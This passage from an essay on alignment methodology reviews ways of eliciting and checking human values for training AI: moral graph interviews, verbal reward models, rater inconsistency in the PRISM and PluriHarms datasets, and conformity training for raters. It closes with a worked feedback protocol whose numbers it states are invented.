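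Claude then sorted each interview into one category based on what the person most wanted from AI. The main report does not mention any step in which people could see or dispute their category. In a separate survey of 51,993 Americans, Anthropic (2026) asked about hopes, fears and regulation. The published results do not cover how Claude should behave.

Meta's deliberative polls gave people more chance to reconsider, though the organisers do not report showing participants a summary of their own answers either.

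### Interviews that produce a written value

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) argues that consultations often collect loose comments and call them values. In an earlier exercise, people voted on one another's statements, and the resulting shared values included that AI should be fun and that it should not give advice.

They define values as criteria for choosing that are not only a means to something else. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend wants one that is open and that is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion expresses something the person cares about for its own sake.

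The Moral Graph Elicitation method starts with a difficult message to an AI, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A language model interviews each participant about what the AI should pay attention to when it replies. The model turns the answers into a values card, a short description of what matters to the participant in that situation, and the participant confirms it. Participants then compare pairs of cards and judge which value is wiser for the situation. The resulting moral graph records these judgments and the situation they apply to, so that a model could learn to follow the values people consider wisest.

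Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three divisive messages. Afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if others hadn't voted their value the wisest. Participants also said they had a clearer idea of what mattered to them.

Everyone went through the procedure, so these results cannot show what the interview added beyond asking people again. Feeling clearer fits the correction account, but people who had just constructed a value would probably feel clearer too. Participants' confirmation of their cards is also weaker evidence than it seems, because many people in Chan's experiments agreed with random descriptions of their priorities. Researchers could test whether people confirm cards too readily by giving some participants a card written for someone else with similar politics.

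The definition of a value also affects what people can report. Klingefjord and colleagues compare the rule of following a religious leader's word with the criterion of finding people with more wisdom and life experience. A believer might approve of that criterion and still think it leaves out the authority of religious teaching. Participants who confirm a card may not prefer it to their original statement, so developers could show them both and let them choose.

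### Dialogues that produce a personal reward model

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) use conversation to learn what one person wants from an AI agent. In their first study, 21 people at a Canadian university judged whether an agent behaved respectfully while collecting apples in a small grid divided into orchards with different owners. In their second, nine people judged what a self-driving car should do when any choice would cause harm.

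The system groups many examples of the agent's behaviour by similarity and shows the person a typical one from each group. The person says whether each is respectful and why. A language model then guesses which features the person is using and proposes others they could consider. For instance, it might tell them that they seem to object whenever the agent takes apples from another orchard, and ask whether it matters if the owner has plenty left. The person responds and can revise their view.

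The system then looks for the example that its current model finds hardest to classify:

uncertainty = 1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|

The uncertainty is 0.9 if the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, but only 0.1 if they are 0.95 and 0.05. The person judges the uncertain example and explains the judgment. A language model then reads the whole conversation and uses it to classify new examples as that person would. Blair and colleagues call this a verbal reward model.

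Across the two studies, it was 9 to 12% more accurate than a version without the reflective dialogue. This helps a developer who wants to predict people's answers after a conversation. But participants labelled all 50 test examples after the dialogue, so the dialogue could have changed the answers it was supposed to predict. Someone who adopted the suggestion about how many apples are left would apply it in the test, and the model whose input included the suggestion would have an advantage.

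The studies had no control group that was asked for labels again without a dialogue, so we don't know how much people's labels would have changed anyway. Another group could discuss features the system picked at random, to test whether any plausible suggestion changes the labels as much as one inferred from the person's own answers.

### When raters contradict themselves

Most preference labels come from people who have no such conversation and rarely see the same item twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found enough repeated or similar items in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, to test how consistent raters are.

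In PRISM, people rated AI responses on a scale from 1 to 100. The same person sometimes rated nearly identical material twice, and in 136 of 683 such pairs (about 20%), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt and response were identical, and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. They based this split on the content of the pairs, so it is an interpretation and not a measurement of what raters were thinking.

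In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words, and 16.7% of the ratings on these pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a more technical wording of much the same request.

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistent raters affect the overall verdict. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five raters and recorded whether the majority considered it harmful. They report that drawing only from the more consistent half of raters, rather than from all of them, flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

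The paper's appendix gives a lower figure. Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. PluriHarms contains 150 prompts, so 17 would be about 11%. The headline figure seems to be the sum of the two counts, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. Keeping a random half of the raters would also change some verdicts, because many prompts are close calls, but the paper does not report how many.

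Another problem is that careful distinctions can raise a person's measured inconsistency. The measure compares how much a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across randomly chosen prompts. Someone who distinguishes a worried question about warning signs from a request for a method will look less consistent than someone who considers every question about self-harm dangerous, though they may have thought harder. This could help explain why the more consistent half rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. A developer who removes the less consistent half may get a stricter model without getting a more accurate record of people's values.

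Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering raters this way improves reward models. Repeating the same items is a better test of consistency, and they suggest including repeats in 5 to 8% of each person's work, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 task.

### Training people to fit the model

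A developer can also change how people answer so that their choices fit the assumptions of the reward model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) by having people compare short segments of an agent's behaviour. Under one common model, people prefer the segment in which the agent earns more reward, while under another they prefer the one in which it makes better decisions. The two models can predict different choices, for example when an agent earns nothing during a segment because it is taking the best route to a large reward that comes just after the segment ends.

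In three experiments, researchers tried to change how people expressed their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. They showed people the quantities that a model uses, trained them to follow the model, or changed the wording of the question. All three brought people's choices closer to the intended model.

That separation is easy to maintain in a game where the experimenters decide what earns points. It is much harder when people judge whether a response is kind or harmful, because teaching them a rule for comparing responses may also teach them what to care about. Raters who have learned the rule will agree with themselves more often, and the developer could mistake this trained consistency for settled values.

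### The choices a designer faces

A developer who lets people reconsider has to decide which answer to keep. Feedback cannot have influenced the first answer. Revising can remove slips and misreadings, and in the retirement experiment it greatly reduced random error. If someone's view is steady and the two answers differ only by chance, averaging them is better than choosing either. But if the person misread the question the first time, the average keeps half the mistake. Developers should therefore store both answers and ask people why they changed their answer.

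The order in which people see their own summary and the group's also matters. Someone who first learns that 80% of people disagree with them may treat their own pattern as an error before considering it. But McLellan thought students needed to see their peers' rankings before their own meant much to them, and a large gap can help someone notice that they misunderstood a question. If developers show people their own summary first and record their answers before showing them the group's, they can measure the effect of each.

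People also need an easy way to reject a summary. One person may think it misdescribes their choices, while another accepts it as accurate but regrets the choices. A single "disagree" button would treat these alike. The first person should be able to correct the description or choose between alternatives, as participants did in WeBuildAI, and the second should be able to revisit particular answers. Some people will reject a summary only because it is unflattering, for instance if it shows they favour responses that share their politics. Keeping the original answers, as the EQ-5D feedback module does, lets the developer check how much these rejections affect the result.

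Asking again after a delay is especially useful when an AI conducts the interview, because talking to an AI can briefly shift the values people report. But a delay costs money, some participants drop out, and people can forget good reasons as well as bad ones. For their most thorough checks, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 20 to 30% of items after one to two weeks. A developer who cannot afford to recontact everyone could recontact a random sample and use the results to judge the rest.

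The hardest decision is whether to include decoys, which are false summaries that test whether people accept whatever they see. Without decoys, a developer cannot tell whether people accept a summary because they recognise their own views or because they defer to it. Deference is a concern because people defend answers they never gave, including choices between AI responses. But decoys deceive people who came to say what they value, and can alter their opinions for at least a week. A milder test is to show people two summaries, tell them that one belongs to someone else, and ask them to find their own. This measures whether people recognise their own summary, but it cannot measure how much an unquestioned summary would sway them, because people who know that one is false will look harder than usual. Developers could use hidden decoys with a small research sample, reveal the deception promptly,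 and use only the answers that those people gave before seeing the decoys.

### A worked protocol

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer wants to know how often an AI assistant should be blunt with users who share a weak business plan. Participants see 20 such plans, each with a blunt reply and an encouraging one, and pick the better reply. The developer then asks most participants directly what percentage of the time the assistant should be blunt in cases like these. Their answers can be compared with the percentage of blunt replies they picked.

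For simplicity, consider people who picked the blunt reply in 14 of 20 choices (70%) but answered 50% when asked directly. The developer randomly assigns them to three groups. The true feedback group sees "14 of 20", and the false feedback group sees "6 of 20" (30%), so both figures are 20 points from what people said. The re-asking control group sees no figure. A fourth group, randomly selected before the direct question is asked, answers it only once, at the end.

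| Group | People | First answer | Figure shown | Final answer | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True feedback | 300 | 50% | 70% | 61% | 58% |
| False feedback | 300 | 50% | 30% | 51% | 53% |
| Re-asking control | 600 | 50% | None | 53% | 53% |
| No second look | 300 | Not asked | None | 58% | 58% |

Seeing the true figure accounts for 8 of the 11 points gained in the first row (61 − 53). The other 3 are probably due to regression to the mean, since the control group also rose by 3 points without seeing anything. The false figure moved people 2 points the other way, relative to the control group (53 − 51).

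If a true and a false figure are equally suggestive, the part of the change that depended on accuracy is:

correction = (true − control) − (control − false) = (61 − 53) − (53 − 51) = 6 points

So about 2 of the 8 points came from suggestion and 6 from correction, where people recognised that the true figure fitted them. If the false feedback group had instead finished at 47%, suggestion would account for 6 points and correction for 2.

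The control group counts twice in this formula, so it has twice as many people. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the correction estimate is √(20²/300 + 20²/300 + 4 × 20²/600), or about 2.3 points. An estimate of 6 points would be reasonably clear, but an estimate of 2 could easily be due to chance.

Nobody knows which members of the fourth group would have said 50% at first, so the developer should compare that group with everyone in the control condition who chose the blunt reply 14 times, whatever they first said. If the fourth group's average is also about 58%, asking twice has had little effect. If it is 66%, the first question has affected people's answers, and the final answers are a poor guide to what people would say when asked only once.

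These results affect which answers the developer uses for training. Ordinary preference labelling would use only the 20 choices and push the model to be blunt about this group's business plans roughly 70% of the time. If most of the change from feedback is correction, as in the table, the developer has a reason to use the revised answers. A cautious target would be 59%, which removes the 2 points due to suggestion and is close to what people said two weeks later. If suggestion explains most of the change, the developer should leave out the revised answers and use the control group's 53%, which measures what people say when asked directly.

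The gap between that figure and 70% would still need an explanation. The developer should let people review and revise their choices, because someone who sees "14 of 20" and still says 50% may regret some of them, or may think these plans deserved more bluntness than most. The developer can train on the labels people keep. For labels that people change, the developer can train one reward model on the original choices and another on the revised ones, then compare how the two score new replies.

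The group averages don't show which people corrected a mistake. Someone in the true feedback group who moved from 50% to 65% might have recognised a pattern or just copied a number. Two weeks later, before explaining how the study worked, the developer could ask that person to judge new business plans. If they choose the blunt reply about as often as their revised answer implies, and still endorse that answer after the explanation, the developer has better reason to use it.
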